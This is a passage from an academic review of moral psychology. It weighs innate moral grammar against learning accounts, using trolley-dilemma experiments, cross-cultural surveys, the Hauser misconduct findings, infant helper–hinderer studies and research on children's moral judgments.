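*Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) distinguishes the claim that moral judgment is intuitive from the claim that emotion drives it. Mikhail accepts the first claim and rejects the second. Greene accepts both for some judgments, but his dual-process theory includes explicit reasoning as well as an alarm-like emotional response. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane explain that, in this theory, explicit reasoning leads people to approve of sacrificing one person to save several.

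If approving of a harm that saves more lives takes deliberate reasoning, a distraction should interfere with it. In 2008 Greene and his co-workers had people watch for a particular digit while they judged difficult dilemmas. As the theory predicts, this slowed answers that favoured saving more lives but not the opposite answers. However, it did not make people favour saving more lives less often. An earlier result has weaker support. Greene's first scanning study had reported that people took longer to approve of a "personal" harm than to condemn it. When Jonathan McGuire and his colleagues reanalysed the data in 2009, they found that this difference came from a few dilemmas in which hardly anyone approved of the harm.

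Touch alone cannot explain what sets off the alarm, because people judge Ned differently from Oscar and Evan differently from Dennis, though none of the four touches anyone.

In 2009, Greene and his co-workers proposed a more exact version of the contact principle. An agent uses "personal force" if his own muscles supply the force that strikes the victim. Shoving a man with a pole involves personal force without touch, and opening a trapdoor under him with a switch involves neither. People objected to the pole about as much as to bare hands, and less to the trapdoor. Frank both touches the man and pushes him, and these results suggest that people object to the push rather than the touch. Personal force also mattered only when the agent used the victim as a means. People disapproved less of an agent who knocked someone aside on his way to a switch.

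These findings favour a combined account. Mikhail's rules do not include muscular force, so they cannot explain why people judge Frank more harshly than Evan. A simple aversion to pushing cannot explain why the purpose of the push matters. Greene can say that the alarm responds to violence used to achieve a goal, but then the mind must work out the agent's plan before the alarm sounds, as Mikhail has always argued.

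The relative importance of these factors also varies between stories. In the boxcar stories, contact mattered about twice as much as intention. In a set of stories about burning, intention made a difference of 1.1 points and contact only 0.2 to 0.4. No theory with a fixed penalty for each factor fits both sets.

Some psychologists explain the results without a specifically moral mechanism. On one such account, people judge by heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes fail. "Don't attack people" is good advice in almost every situation, so people may keep applying it on the footbridge, where following it results in four more deaths. In support of a related explanation, Cushman and Young (2011) found that the contrasts between acting and failing to act, and between means and side effects, also affect how people represent events in nonmoral terms, and that these representations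 help explain the moral verdicts. For example, people might see Evan as more clearly the cause of a death than Jeff, and so condemn him more. Their findings support the suggestion that most of the structure in Mikhail's act trees comes from a general understanding of action.

The main results have replicated well. *What Is Learned from 70,000 Responses to Trolley Scenarios?*, a discussion on the philosophy site Daily Nous, describes a study that found the same order of approval as earlier work, with the Switch case first, the loop second and the Footbridge case last. Carlota Batres, who worked on a study in 45 countries, reported that people everywhere were less willing to accept a sacrifice that required personal force, according to IFLScience's *People react to the trolley problem the same way across the planet*. The order of approval does not decide between the theories, because Mikhail,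 Greene and the defenders of heuristics all expect the Footbridge case to come last.

### Principles that fit without causing

Nichols objects more generally that a principle can match people's verdicts without playing any part in producing them, just as an equation can describe a ball's path without helping a player catch it. People's answers may conform to double effect because of several simpler processes, none of which represents the principle.

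A good fit is also limited evidence, because philosophers designed the principle to fit by testing it against their own intuitions about cases. Cushman and Greene (2011) suggest that this practice may be continuous with the ordinary habit of rationalising an emotional reaction. If a principle built from such reactions then predicts the public's reactions, this shows that philosophers and the public react alike, but not that either group uses the principle.

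Nichols and the philosopher Ron Mallon illustrated the alternative in 2006 with stories about teacups. In one, a mother forbids Billy to break any of her cups, and he diverts a toy train from a track with five cups on it to a track with one. In another, Susie is under the same order and throws a cup at a toy truck to stop it from crushing five others. People were more likely to say that Susie had broken the rule, though they mostly thought both children had done the right thing. Something like the contrast between Denise and Frank thus appears even though breaking a cup is not battery and hardly provokes alarm about violence. People seem to understand an ordinary prohibition as applying more clearly to what someone does on purpose. If so, a child who learns "don't kill" may not need a further principle about side effects.

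The controlled pairs of stories answer part of this objection. The researchers changed only one feature at a time, so they can say that the feature itself affected the ratings, but not how. An average shift of half a point on a seven-point scale looks more like one influence among several than like a rule that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden.

### Split verdicts on the loop track

Answers about the loop are the hardest for a theory of shared principles to explain. 56% of people permit Ned's act and 44% forbid it. The same split could come from either two groups with different principles or many individuals who are unsure and could have answered either way.

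Asking each person about both Ned and Oscar might have settled this. But when the researchers did so in a single session, only 5.8% gave different verdicts, although the first answers imply that at least 16% would distinguish the cases. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people repeated their answers because the stories looked so similar. But people may also have noticed the difference and decided that it did not matter. Similarly, Bartels (2008) found that when people evaluated both choices together, the total harm affected their approval, but whether the harm was done or allowed did not.

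On Rawls's view, a verdict that someone reaches while comparing both cases might well deserve more trust. But the distinction does not always disappear when people see both. The 332 people who rated 32 stories saw both members of every pair, scattered among the others, and still rated intended harm as worse.

Hauser and colleagues also asked people who had judged only one of the loop cases to judge the other, on average 20 weeks after the first. Of the 207 who replied, 33% permitted Oscar's act and forbade Ned's. This figure is difficult to interpret because the researchers had contacted only people who had forbidden Ned's act or permitted Oscar's. Nobody in this group could show the reverse pattern, so there is no way to tell how many changed their answers merely because time had passed.

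The wording may have contributed too. In Oscar's story, a man stands in front of a heavy object. In Ned's, there is a heavy object on the track, and "the heavy object is a man". Some readers may have reacted to this description of a person as an object. A Kantian would say that treating the man as an object is what is wrong with using him as a means, but an experimenter would want to check whether the result holds with more neutral wording.

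### What the misconduct findings covered

Hauser, who led the website study, left Harvard after investigators found that he had committed research misconduct. In August 2010 the dean of his faculty, Michael Smith, wrote that Hauser was solely responsible for eight instances. Harvard Magazine's *FAS dean details Hauser scientific misconduct* (2010) reports problems with how he acquired, analysed and kept data and how he reported methods and results. The misconduct affected three published papers, none of them about trolley cases. Discover identifies them as a 2002 article in *Cognition* and two from 2007, in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* and *Science*.

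The dean did not name the studies behind the other five instances. WBUR's *Harvard* (2010) reports only that they either led to no publication or had their problems corrected before publication.

The federal Office of Research Integrity gave a fuller account in the Federal Register's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2012). All six of its findings, including those about the three published papers, concern experiments on tamarins or rhesus monkeys. The most serious is that Hauser fabricated half the data in a graph about how tamarins respond to patterns of syllables. In other cases he falsified the coding of monkeys' responses or misdescribed the methods. Hauser neither admitted nor denied misconduct, but he agreed to three years of supervision for any research funded by the US Public Health Service.

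The official findings therefore neither implicate nor clear the trolley studies. The federal notice covers research that the National Institutes of Health had supported, whereas a Guggenheim award paid for the 2007 trolley paper. Language Log's *ICYMI* quotes a *Boston Globe* article on Harvard's internal report, which describes Hauser changing data to produce an effect he wanted. Hauser complained to The Harvard Crimson that people doubted all his work because of a few papers and unpublished studies, and said that independent researchers had replicated many of his findings.

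That defence holds for the verdicts on trolley cases, since other groups have found the same order of approval in much larger samples. The figures on justification depend more heavily on the original papers. Cushman and Young, not Hauser, did most of the coding, but they were testing their own hypothesis. In the 2006 study, the two coders also agreed only modestly beyond chance about which explanations failed to account for a person's verdicts.

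## Surveys across cultures and comparisons of legal systems

Most visitors to Hauser's website were American, so their agreement may reflect a shared culture rather than an innate moral grammar. Other researchers have since put similar cases to people in dozens of countries and in a few remote villages. Scholars have also searched ethnographies and criminal codes for rules that every society has.

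### One order in 42 countries

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) report the largest survey in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. They had built a website, the Moral Machine, to study the ethics of self-driving cars, and in 2017 they added three older dilemmas: the Switch case, the Footbridge case and a Loop case like Ned's, in which the body of the man on the side track stops the trolley. About 70,000 people, including at least 200 from each of the 42 countries, judged all three dilemmas by choosing what a man in blue should do. Each person answered in one of ten languages.

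In every country, people were most willing to sacrifice the one man in the Switch case (country average 81%), less willing in the Loop case (72%) and least willing in the Footbridge case (51%). The gap between Switch and Loop is small, and an earlier project with much smaller samples had found it reliably in only 11 of 19 countries. In the new data, national estimates of this gap converged as the number of participants rose, as one would expect if the gap is much the same everywhere. Estimates of the gap between Loop and Footbridge spread further apart, which suggests that culture affects how strongly people object to pushing the man.

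The shared order gives Mikhail's model only limited support. Under the model, the sacrifice is forbidden in both the Loop and Footbridge cases, yet 72% of people chose it in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The survey also had no counterpart to Oscar's story, so people may have been put off by the unusual track rather than by the use of the man as a means. The order also does not show that most people distinguish the cases. With these averages, as many as 70% of people could have given the same answer to all three dilemmas, 51% always sacrificing the man and 19% never doing so, while the other 30% produced the order.

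The participants were also unrepresentative of their countries. Of the roughly 20,000 who answered questions about themselves, three-quarters were men, three-quarters were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Students in Seoul and São Paulo who visit such a website may have seen the same films and taken similar courses. The participants' youth may help explain why 51% accepted the Footbridge sacrifice, compared with 11% of Hauser's visitors. Awad and colleagues cite data in which about 45% to 60% of people born after 1990 accept sacrifices of this kind.

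### Why some countries accept fewer sacrifices

Countries differed widely in how many sacrifices people accepted. Awad and colleagues link this to relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can find new friends and partners. Earlier research showed that people who endorse sacrificing one to save five seem less trustworthy to others. Making that impression is risky where friends are hard to replace. As this explanation predicts, people accepted more sacrifices in countries with higher relational mobility. The correlations were 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge, and the association remained after controlling for individualism, wealth and religiosity.

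The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the correlations suggest. Relational mobility had been measured in only 23 of the countries, and the pattern came mostly from the Asian ones. The reported significance levels imply that there were only six of these. The research on trustworthiness came from Western countries, where relational mobility is high. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that one could also have predicted the opposite result, because people who compete for new friends have their own reasons to seem trustworthy.

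Even if the explanation is right, the countries could differ in either competence or performance. Awad and colleagues suggest that social pressure may stop people from expressing an unpopular view, or may make the view "unthinkable" to them. If it only stops them from expressing the view, people in two countries could have the same principles and report them differently, but if it makes the view unthinkable, their principles may have diverged.

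Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, tested which of Greene's findings hold outside the West. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, they found more support for the sacrifice in the Switch case than in the Footbridge case in all 45 countries they studied. People also objected more to personal force in the Eastern, Southern and Western groups of countries. Greene had found that personal force matters only when the agent uses the victim as a means. The evidence for this was inconclusive in the East and South, because the result depended on which participants the researchers excluded. The aversion to pushing therefore seems widespread, but Greene's finding about means, which requires people to work out the agent's plan, is well supported only in the West. Bago and colleagues found no strong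 link between people's answers and how individualist or collectivist their countries were.

### How much intention matters

Internet surveys leave out the people whose moral views are least likely to have come from shared books and laws. For *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

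The stories described four offences: hitting someone, poisoning a village well, stealing a bag and breaking a food taboo. In some versions the person acted on purpose or had a motive, while in others he acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. For example, he might take another man's bag because he had seen valuables in it, or because he mistook it for his own. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

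Across the whole sample, the odds of a judgment one point harsher were five times as high when the act was intentional. The factor ranged from 1.5 for the food taboo to 20 for theft. The effect of intent also varied greatly between societies. It was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and not significant overall among the Himba, herders in southern Africa, or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. Participants considered poisoning a well the most harmful of the four acts, but in some societies they judged it about as harshly whether or not it was deliberate.

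The researchers also told stories in which a man hits someone for a reason that might excuse him. Virtually every society, including Yasawa, largely excused a man who was defending himself or who needed to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes were strong excuses in Los Angeles but no excuse on Yasawa. Nobody excused a man who sincerely believed that hitting a weak person to toughen him up was praiseworthy. Barrett and colleagues conclude that people everywhere take some account of an agent's reasons, but that the role of intention varies between societies.

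The results from the societies where intent seemed not to matter call for caution. Each society had about 32 participants, who heard one story about each offence, so only about 16 people judged a poisoning with high intent and about 16 judged one with low intent. A moderate effect could easily go undetected in groups this small. Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* objects that the cases may not be numerically comparable across societies at all, and cites an observation that Yasawans often consider an offence more permissible the more distant the victim. If Yasawans pictured a stranger's bag being stolen and Angelenos pictured a neighbour's, they would be judging different thefts.

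People may also understand intention without using it in their answers. Some Pacific societies have norms against speculating about other people's minds, and Barrett and colleagues mention that Yasawa is in this region. In a later experiment, Yasawans who were prompted to think about thoughts judged failed attempts to do harm more severely than accidents. If a brief prompt can bring intention into their judgments, it seems more likely that they don't habitually attend to intention than that they lack a moral principle about it.

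Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, reach a similar conclusion about Madagascar. People there expect catastrophe to follow incest even when the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community must repair the damage through rituals. But when Astuti and Bloch examined how people reason about other wrongs, they found that people understand the role of intention well, even in cases of incest. The rituals address a separate worry about what incest does to society, which remains even when the couple are blameless. An anthropologist who recorded only the response to incest would underestimate what Malagasy people know about blame.

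### Villages in Mexico, Nicaragua and Papua

In *Mayan morality* (2010), Abarbanell and Hauser gave Maya farmers in Mexico dilemmas about harm in their own language, Tseltal. Like Westerners, the Maya judged harm more severely when it involved physical contact or was used as a means to an end. But they did not judge harmful acts more severely than harmful failures to act, although Hauser's earlier participants had found the principle that acts are worse the easiest to state. Abarbanell and Hauser suspected that people in a close-knit community have stronger obligations to one another. They suggested that some psychological distinctions may be "moral absolutes" (quoted in The Psychologist), while others depend on a culture's way of life.

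Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, found the same lack of a distinction between acts and omissions in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito farmers in Nicaragua. In one pair of stories, a truck is heading for five people, and a bystander either says nothing as a man walks into its path or calls the man into the road. The villagers rated the two choices almost equally and considered both good, whereas the Maya had considered both equally bad.

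The villagers accepted sacrifices more readily than almost any other group. In their first study, Winking and Koster presented one dilemma per interview and asked people whether they would act.

| Participants | Question | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors to Hauser's website | Is it permissible? | 89% | 56% | 11% |
| 42 countries (Awad and colleagues) | What should he do? | 81% | 72% | 51% |
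| Nicaraguan village (Winking and Koster) | Would you do it? | 94% | Not asked | 78% |

The questions differed, so the percentages are hard to compare exactly, but those differences can hardly explain a range from 11% to 78%. With only 32 people per story, the village's own gap between Switch and Footbridge could be due to chance. The gap was clearer in a version about stampeding cattle, where 94% were willing to close a gate to redirect the herd towards one man and 62% were willing to push a man in front of it. But when 120 villagers rated such acts from "very bad" to "very good" in a second study, they did not rate pushing significantly worse than redirecting in either version. Winking and Koster think the villagers probably share the usual aversion to pushing. If so, it must be weak, since the second study was large enough to detect a moderate effect. Among people interviewed in both rounds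 of the first study, the share of refusals rose from 9% to 28%, which also raises doubts about its reliability.

The villagers' spontaneous comments help explain their verdicts. One said that five deaths would be a great burden on the community because it takes so much work to bury people. Others mentioned the children who would be left without fathers, or said that there are few Mayangna. These considerations make the loss of five men worse, but they rarely occur to an American student thinking about strangers on a track.

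Winking and Koster describe an earlier study, by the psychologist Piotr Sorokowski and his colleagues, of the Yali of Papua, in Indonesia. Unlike the Nicaraguans, the Yali rarely chose to sacrifice one man to save others, apparently because they expected his relatives to take revenge. Someone who expects one killing to lead to several more can refuse the sacrifice in order to save lives. The Yali and the Nicaraguans might therefore give opposite answers while applying the same principle to different facts. Psychologists who count answers without asking what people expect to happen can mistake a disagreement about consequences for a disagreement about morality.

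### Rules in ethnographies and criminal codes

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry argues that morality is a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, such as how to divide a disputed resource. *Trust and Cooperation* lists the seven kinds of morality his theory predicts: family values, group loyalty, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness and property rights. Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory with the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies. They searched the records of 60 societies for passages that called the corresponding behaviour good or bad, and the descriptions were uniformly positive.

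In 2024, Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work to the other 196 societies in the archive. They used a computer program to count words associated with each of the seven kinds of morality, rather than reading the passages themselves, and again found most of the seven in most societies. This method covers far more text, but a word count cannot reliably show whether an ethnographer is praising loyalty, describing its absence or reporting what a missionary said about it.

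Both methods show that a value is present somewhere in a society's moral talk, but societies that share a value can still disagree deeply about what it requires. Two societies can both admire loyalty to kin, for example, and disagree about whether an official may hire his brother. When an ethnography does not mention a rule, it is also hard to tell whether the society lacked the rule or the ethnographer did not ask about it. *Gods are watching and so what?* lists further weaknesses of such archives, including systematically missing information and samples that do not represent the world's cultures. Because the researchers searched only for cooperative values, their results cannot show whether other values are equally common.

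Dwyer based her argument for nativism on the claim that children all over the world distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. But Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin (2021), in *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, describe studies in which people in India and Brazil gave moral weight to rules about purity and group loyalty that Americans treated as matters of convention or personal choice. Even if children in all these places learn the distinction, they do not classify the same rules as moral.

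Homicide is a promising place to look for a universal rule. In *Is the Prohibition of Homicide Universal?*, Mikhail (2009) takes his evidence from comparative criminal law. Awad and colleagues cite his article when they write that every culture prohibits at least some form of homicide, but that cultures disagree about which forms are wrong, for example over what counts as self-defence or provocation. Whether the rule is universal depends on how a researcher describes it. A ban on murder is universal almost by definition, since murder means wrongful killing, but a society that permits war or execution does not forbid all killing. The interesting claim is that legal systems recognise similar exceptions.

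*Murder as a Crime Under International Law* (2004) gives this claim some support. It briefly compares the major legal systems and concludes that, despite their differences, they draw many of the same distinctions about murder. Roman law and Anglo-American law both separated justifiable and excusable killings from criminal ones, though they divided up the criminal ones differently. But a legal code records what legislators and judges decided, often long ago, and may differ from what ordinary people think. Modern codes allow insanity and mistake as possible defences to killing, whereas the Yasawans did not accept either as an excuse even for hitting someone. Comparing only the laws of states would make these excuses look more universal than they are.

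### Are the differences parameters?

Hauser and colleagues can accept most of this variation, because they hypothesize that each culture chooses among options that a shared principle leaves open. Carchidi's *The Nature of Morals* (2019) likewise defends universal moral grammar by arguing that moral diversity is real but that human biology severely limits it. However, one can invent a parameter to explain any difference after discovering it.

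In linguistics, a single parameter setting was meant to determine several features of a language. English puts a verb before its object ("eat rice") and a preposition before its noun ("from Kyoto"), while Japanese reverses both orders. A linguist who learns the order of verb and object in an unfamiliar language can predict the other order, and the prediction can turn out to be wrong.

A similar moral parameter that determined whether a culture considers an agent's reasons would not fit the evidence. It would predict that the Yasawans, who judged deliberate and accidental wrongs much alike, also ignored self-defence, but they accepted it as an excuse. It would also predict that intention matters for every offence in Los Angeles, where it affected judgments most, but a driver there who speeds by accident still gets a ticket. A nativist could propose a separate parameter for each offence and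 each excuse, but then no parameter's setting would predict another's, and the hypothesis would only redescribe the results.

The effect of intention also seems to vary by degrees. Haidt and his co-workers accept this kind of variation in their own theory. Bentahila and colleagues explain that it treats five moral concerns like the sliders on an equaliser, so each culture can turn loyalty or purity up or down. Sliders fit the survey results better than an on-off switch does, but because they can stop anywhere, they exclude very few moral systems. The slider model therefore supports *innate biases* rather than *principles with parameters*.

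The distinction between acting and failing to act is a better candidate for a parameter, since two villages seem to lack it. But Winking and Koster mention an experiment by Haidt and Jonathan Baron in which people who drew this distinction for strangers stopped drawing it for friends. Maya farmers may follow the same principle as Americans but imagine the people in the stories as neighbours. Researchers could test this by telling the Maya that everyone in the story is a stranger from a distant city, and telling Americans that they are all cousins. If the two groups agreed, there would be no need for a parameter. If the difference remained, and also predicted how harshly each group blames a man who fails to warn others about a flood, that would support the parameter hypothesis.

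Defenders of the hypothesis could also name in advance a moral system that it rules out, so that finding a society with that system would count against it. They might say, for example, that a culture can ignore intention but cannot treat accidents as worse than deliberate harm. None of the ten societies that Barrett and colleagues studied judged accidents more harshly than deliberate harm overall. This is only weak evidence for an innate limit, because people who hurt others on purpose are more likely to do it again, which gives any society a practical reason to watch them more closely.

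### From universal to innate

A universal practice need not be innate. Every known society cooks food, for example, but people have to learn how. Some writers nonetheless infer innateness directly from universality. *How “moral” are the principles of biomedical ethics?* asserts that to the extent that moral values and the processes behind them are universal, "they are built into us by evolution". Carchidi, although a nativist, accepts that agreement on norms does not show that the norms are innate. He claims innateness only for the intuitions behind them.

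A rule can become universal because every society faces the same problem. People cannot farm, trade or raise children together if anyone may kill anyone else, so each society has reason to adopt a ban on killing independently. Curry's seven values all address problems of this kind, so his own theory can explain their spread without a moral instinct. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) use evolutionary game theory to explain rigid rules by a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. If a rigid rule is advantageous in most societies, people could arrive at it by cultural trial and error as well as by genetic evolution.

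Bentahila and colleagues cite a review of 75 studies in 23 countries which suggests that the first two levels of Kohlberg's theory of moral development are universal. At the first level, children obey rules because they fear punishment. Small children everywhere depend on adults who are stronger than they are, so they could all learn to do this from experience.

A rule can also be universal without any gene for it, because a group of early humans invented it and taught it to their children, whose descendants carried it to every continent. Societies also copy one another. Britain and France exported their laws to their colonies, so a hundred similar criminal codes may come from only a few independent discoveries. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889 when a colleague counted related societies as separate evidence.

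The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, came from many cultures but were clearly in contact with each other. Carchidi argues that they could agree because they shared innate moral intuitions. But he also reports that UN staff first studied the world's existing constitutions and declarations of rights, and that the drafting took two years of often contentious debate. Under these conditions, delegates can reach agreement by learning from each other and compromising, as they do over trade.

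Studying small communities reduces the problem of contact, which is one reason Barrett and colleagues chose them, but does not eliminate it. The Nicaraguan villagers attend a Catholic church and use English loanwords. Shared problems are even harder to rule out, because people in the most isolated community also have to live together. The best evidence for nativism would be a distinction that people everywhere draw even though it solves no practical problem. The contrast between Ned and Oscar might qualify, but neither Awad and colleagues nor Winking and Koster included Oscar's story. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* therefore justifiably criticizes Awad and colleagues for attributing the shared order of the cases to basic cognitive processes without supporting evidence. Even if Awad and colleagues are right, those processes may belong to a general understanding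 of action rather than to morality.

A universal tendency can also be one that we should resist. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn a wrong less if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approved of it. This may well be part of human nature, and busy people have practical reasons to worry most about wrongs close to home. But a beating hurts its victim just as much if it happens in a distant country or if a chief approves of it.

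## Infants, children and patients

Adults in different countries may agree about morality because they have all had to learn to live with other people. Infants have had much less time to learn, so nativists have looked for the beginnings of morality in them. Psychologists have also asked when older children start to judge as adults do, and whether brain damage or psychopathy can impair moral judgment while leaving other abilities intact.

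### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants aged six and ten months a puppet show in which a wooden shape with large eyes, the Climber, tries to get up a steep hill but slides back. In one ending, a shape called the Helper pushes the Climber up from below, and in the other, a shape called the Hinderer pushes it down from above. Each infant watched the two endings in turn until she looked at them much less than at first. An experimenter who did not know which shape had helped then offered her both, and 26 of the 28 infants reached for the Helper.

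To check whether the infants simply liked upward pushes, the researchers showed other infants the same pushes applied to a shape that had no eyes and never moved by itself. These infants had no clear preference. In a third experiment, infants preferred the Helper to a shape that had taken no part, and preferred that shape to the Hinderer.

Critics pointed out that the Climber bounced when it reached the top, so infants might have liked whichever shape they associated with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested this by varying the bouncing and whether the Climber gazed up at its goal. She concluded that the gaze drove the preference, which makes sense if infants have to recognize the Climber's goal before they can tell which shape is helping.

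Other laboratories had less success. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) twice failed to repeat a related experiment in which a puppet tries to open a box. In the original experiment, 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper. With so few infants, the true rate could still be as high as two-thirds.

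ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant experiments in many laboratories at once, then studied the question. Hamlin helped plan the project, which used a filmed version of the show based on her 2015 experiments. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues report in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* that 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old, of whom 567 provided usable data. Among those who saw the Climber, 49% chose the Helper. Among those who saw a lifeless object instead, 56% chose the shape that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance, and this result from such a large sample is very hard to reconcile with a true rate near the original 93%.

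Hamlin still holds that infants prefer helpers. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, argue that the preference remains when researchers pool the available studies, including failed replications. But pooled estimates can be too high, because small studies are more likely to be published when they succeed. The paper also reports a new experiment, run over Zoom, in which one puppet returns a ball that another has dropped and a third takes it away. Eleven-month-olds looked more at the puppet that returned the ball. This supports Hamlin's view, though an infant who looks longer at a puppet does not necessarily like it better.

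The preference was also easily disrupted. In two further experiments, some puppets behaved out of character in one of their five acts. When that act came last, infants looked more at the more helpful puppet in only one of the planned analyses. When it came first, they showed no preference.

Perhaps infants do prefer helpers, but the hill films failed to show it. If so, the researchers who knew the subject best could not predict which films would work, so the theory needs a better account of when infants show the preference. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a 2026 retrospective on the consortium's first decade, warns that larger samples alone cannot overcome the limits of current methods.

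Hamlin also worked on a study of five-day-old babies, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. She discusses it in *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), an episode of the podcast It's Innate. The episode notes describe the main finding as a preference for helping events over hindering ones. Five-day-olds have had almost no chance to learn about helping, so if other laboratories confirm the result, it will be good evidence that people's attention to helping is partly innate. But a baby who prefers to watch one event has not necessarily judged anyone in it, and newborns see so poorly that they may be responding to some simpler feature of the movement.

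Infant experiments of this kind can therefore help to distinguish *innate biases* from *general learning*, but only if the bias counts as moral, which Prinz would deny. The experiments cannot support *fixed principles* or *principles with parameters* over *innate biases*, because they do not test whether infants follow a principle. A negative result does not refute nativism, because innate traits can appear late, as adult teeth do.

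### When intentions begin to matter

Piaget told children about a boy who opens a door and accidentally breaks fifteen cups behind it, and another who breaks one cup while trying to steal jam. Many of the younger children thought the first boy was naughtier, and Piaget concluded that they judged by the amount of damage. But neither boy meant to break anything, and the damage was unequal, so the stories were a poor test of whether children care about intentions.

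In 2013, Cushman and colleagues separated intention from outcome in stories for children aged four to eight. Older children condemned accidents less than younger children did, and failed attempts to do harm more. Their judgments of who was naughty changed before their judgments of who deserved punishment. The shift looks too gradual to be the sudden appearance of a principle, but an innate principle could still be involved. To excuse an accident, a child has to keep in mind what the person wrongly believed, and young children find this hard even in stories that have nothing to do with morality.

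Children seem to distinguish the trolley cases earlier. In *Mechanisms of Moral Development*, Rottman and Young describe a 2010 study by Sandra Pellizzoni and her colleagues, in which three- to five-year-olds judged child-friendly versions of the Switch and Footbridge cases as adults do. Rottman and Young consider this a sign of innate principles, but the children may only have been objecting to the push in Footbridge.

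Sydney Levine and Alan Leslie reported in 2022 that preschoolers judge harm differently depending on whether it is a means to someone's goal or a side effect. If this holds up, children draw the distinction well before anyone teaches them moral philosophy. They may still have learned it from the blame they witness, as Nichols proposes, or from a general understanding of what people are trying to do. Their age alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations from an innate principle of double effect.

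### Children and their mothers

If one innate grammar produces everyone's verdicts, a child has no obvious reason to agree with her own mother more than with other mothers. Dworazik, Kärtner and colleagues (2019), in *Young Children Respond to Moral Dilemmas Like Their Mothers*, tested this with 56 German children aged three to six. In their stories, a ball rolls towards a group of children, and nobody dies. Jean-Tron, Garduño-Espinosa and colleagues (2026), in *Early ethics*, repeated the study with 75 children and their mothers at a hospital in Mexico City. The table shows how many favoured each act.

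| Act | German mothers | German children | Mexican mothers | Mexican children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the ball from five children onto one | 79% | 77% | 83% | 65% |
| Open a trapdoor so that a child falls and stops the ball | 36% | 57% | 60% | 55% |
| Push that child off a bridge to stop the ball | 18% | 55% | 23% | 45% |
| Shove a child out of the way, hurting him slightly | 82% | 75% | 37% | 55% |
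| Divert the ball from a pile of toys onto a child | 9% | 37% | 5% | 39% |

Mothers in both countries were more willing to divert the ball than to open the trapdoor, and more willing to open the trapdoor than to push. The German children also distinguished diverting the ball from opening the trapdoor, but not opening the trapdoor from pushing. Dworazik and colleagues interpret the first distinction as a sign of double effect. The Mexican children showed no statistically significant difference in either comparison, and Jean-Tron and colleagues conclude that the children had not yet acquired either principle.

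That conclusion is too strong. The Mexican children ranked the three acts in the same order as their mothers, with gaps of about ten percentage points that could easily go undetected in a sample of 75 children. Chance could also account for the difference between the two countries' children. Diverting a ball and dropping a child in front of it differ in more than whether the harm is a means or a side effect, which further weakens the German evidence for double effect.

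Some children may not have followed the stories. More than a third in each country chose to let a ball hit a child in order to save toys, perhaps because doing something seemed more interesting than doing nothing. The researchers checked comprehension by asking whether the children in the story could see the ball, which does not show that a listener knew who would get hurt. In a control story, the only way to save one child was to divert the ball onto five others. The Mexican children had no clear preference, and Jean-Tron and colleagues report that the mothers favoured diverting it. Either the paper contains an error or the mothers misunderstood the story too. A researcher could mistake these lapses of performance for missing competence.

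Dworazik and colleagues measured resemblance within families by comparing each child's five answers with her mother's. Two people often agree by chance when most people give the same answer, so they also reshuffled the pairs at random a thousand times. Real pairs agreed on 71% of answers and random pairs on 57.5%. In Mexico the figures were 56% and 48%, and the agreement was not significant for any single dilemma. Jean-Tron and colleagues suggest that poverty or chronic illness, which was common among their young patients, may explain the weaker resemblance.

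A child may resemble her mother because she learned from her or because she inherited some of her temperament. These studies could not separate the two explanations, though studies of adopted children could help. Resemblance within families is slightly difficult for *fixed principles* to explain, and its defenders have to attribute the resemblance to performance or to different beliefs about the facts. The resemblance fits *general learning*, *innate biases* and, if families can set parameters differently, *principles with parameters*, so it gives little reason to prefer any one of these three.

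### Moral and conventional rules

Kohlberg and Piaget thought that young children do not distinguish moral rules from mere conventions. Turiel, a student of Kohlberg's, devised a test to show that they do. Stich (2024), in *The Cognitive Science of Moral Judgment and the Tower of Babel Problem*, describes its four steps:

1. The experimenter tells the child about a transgression, such as pushing another child off a swing.
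2. She asks whether it was OK.
3. She asks whether it would be OK in another country, or when the child's grandparents were young.
4. She asks whether it would be OK if a teacher said there was no rule against it.

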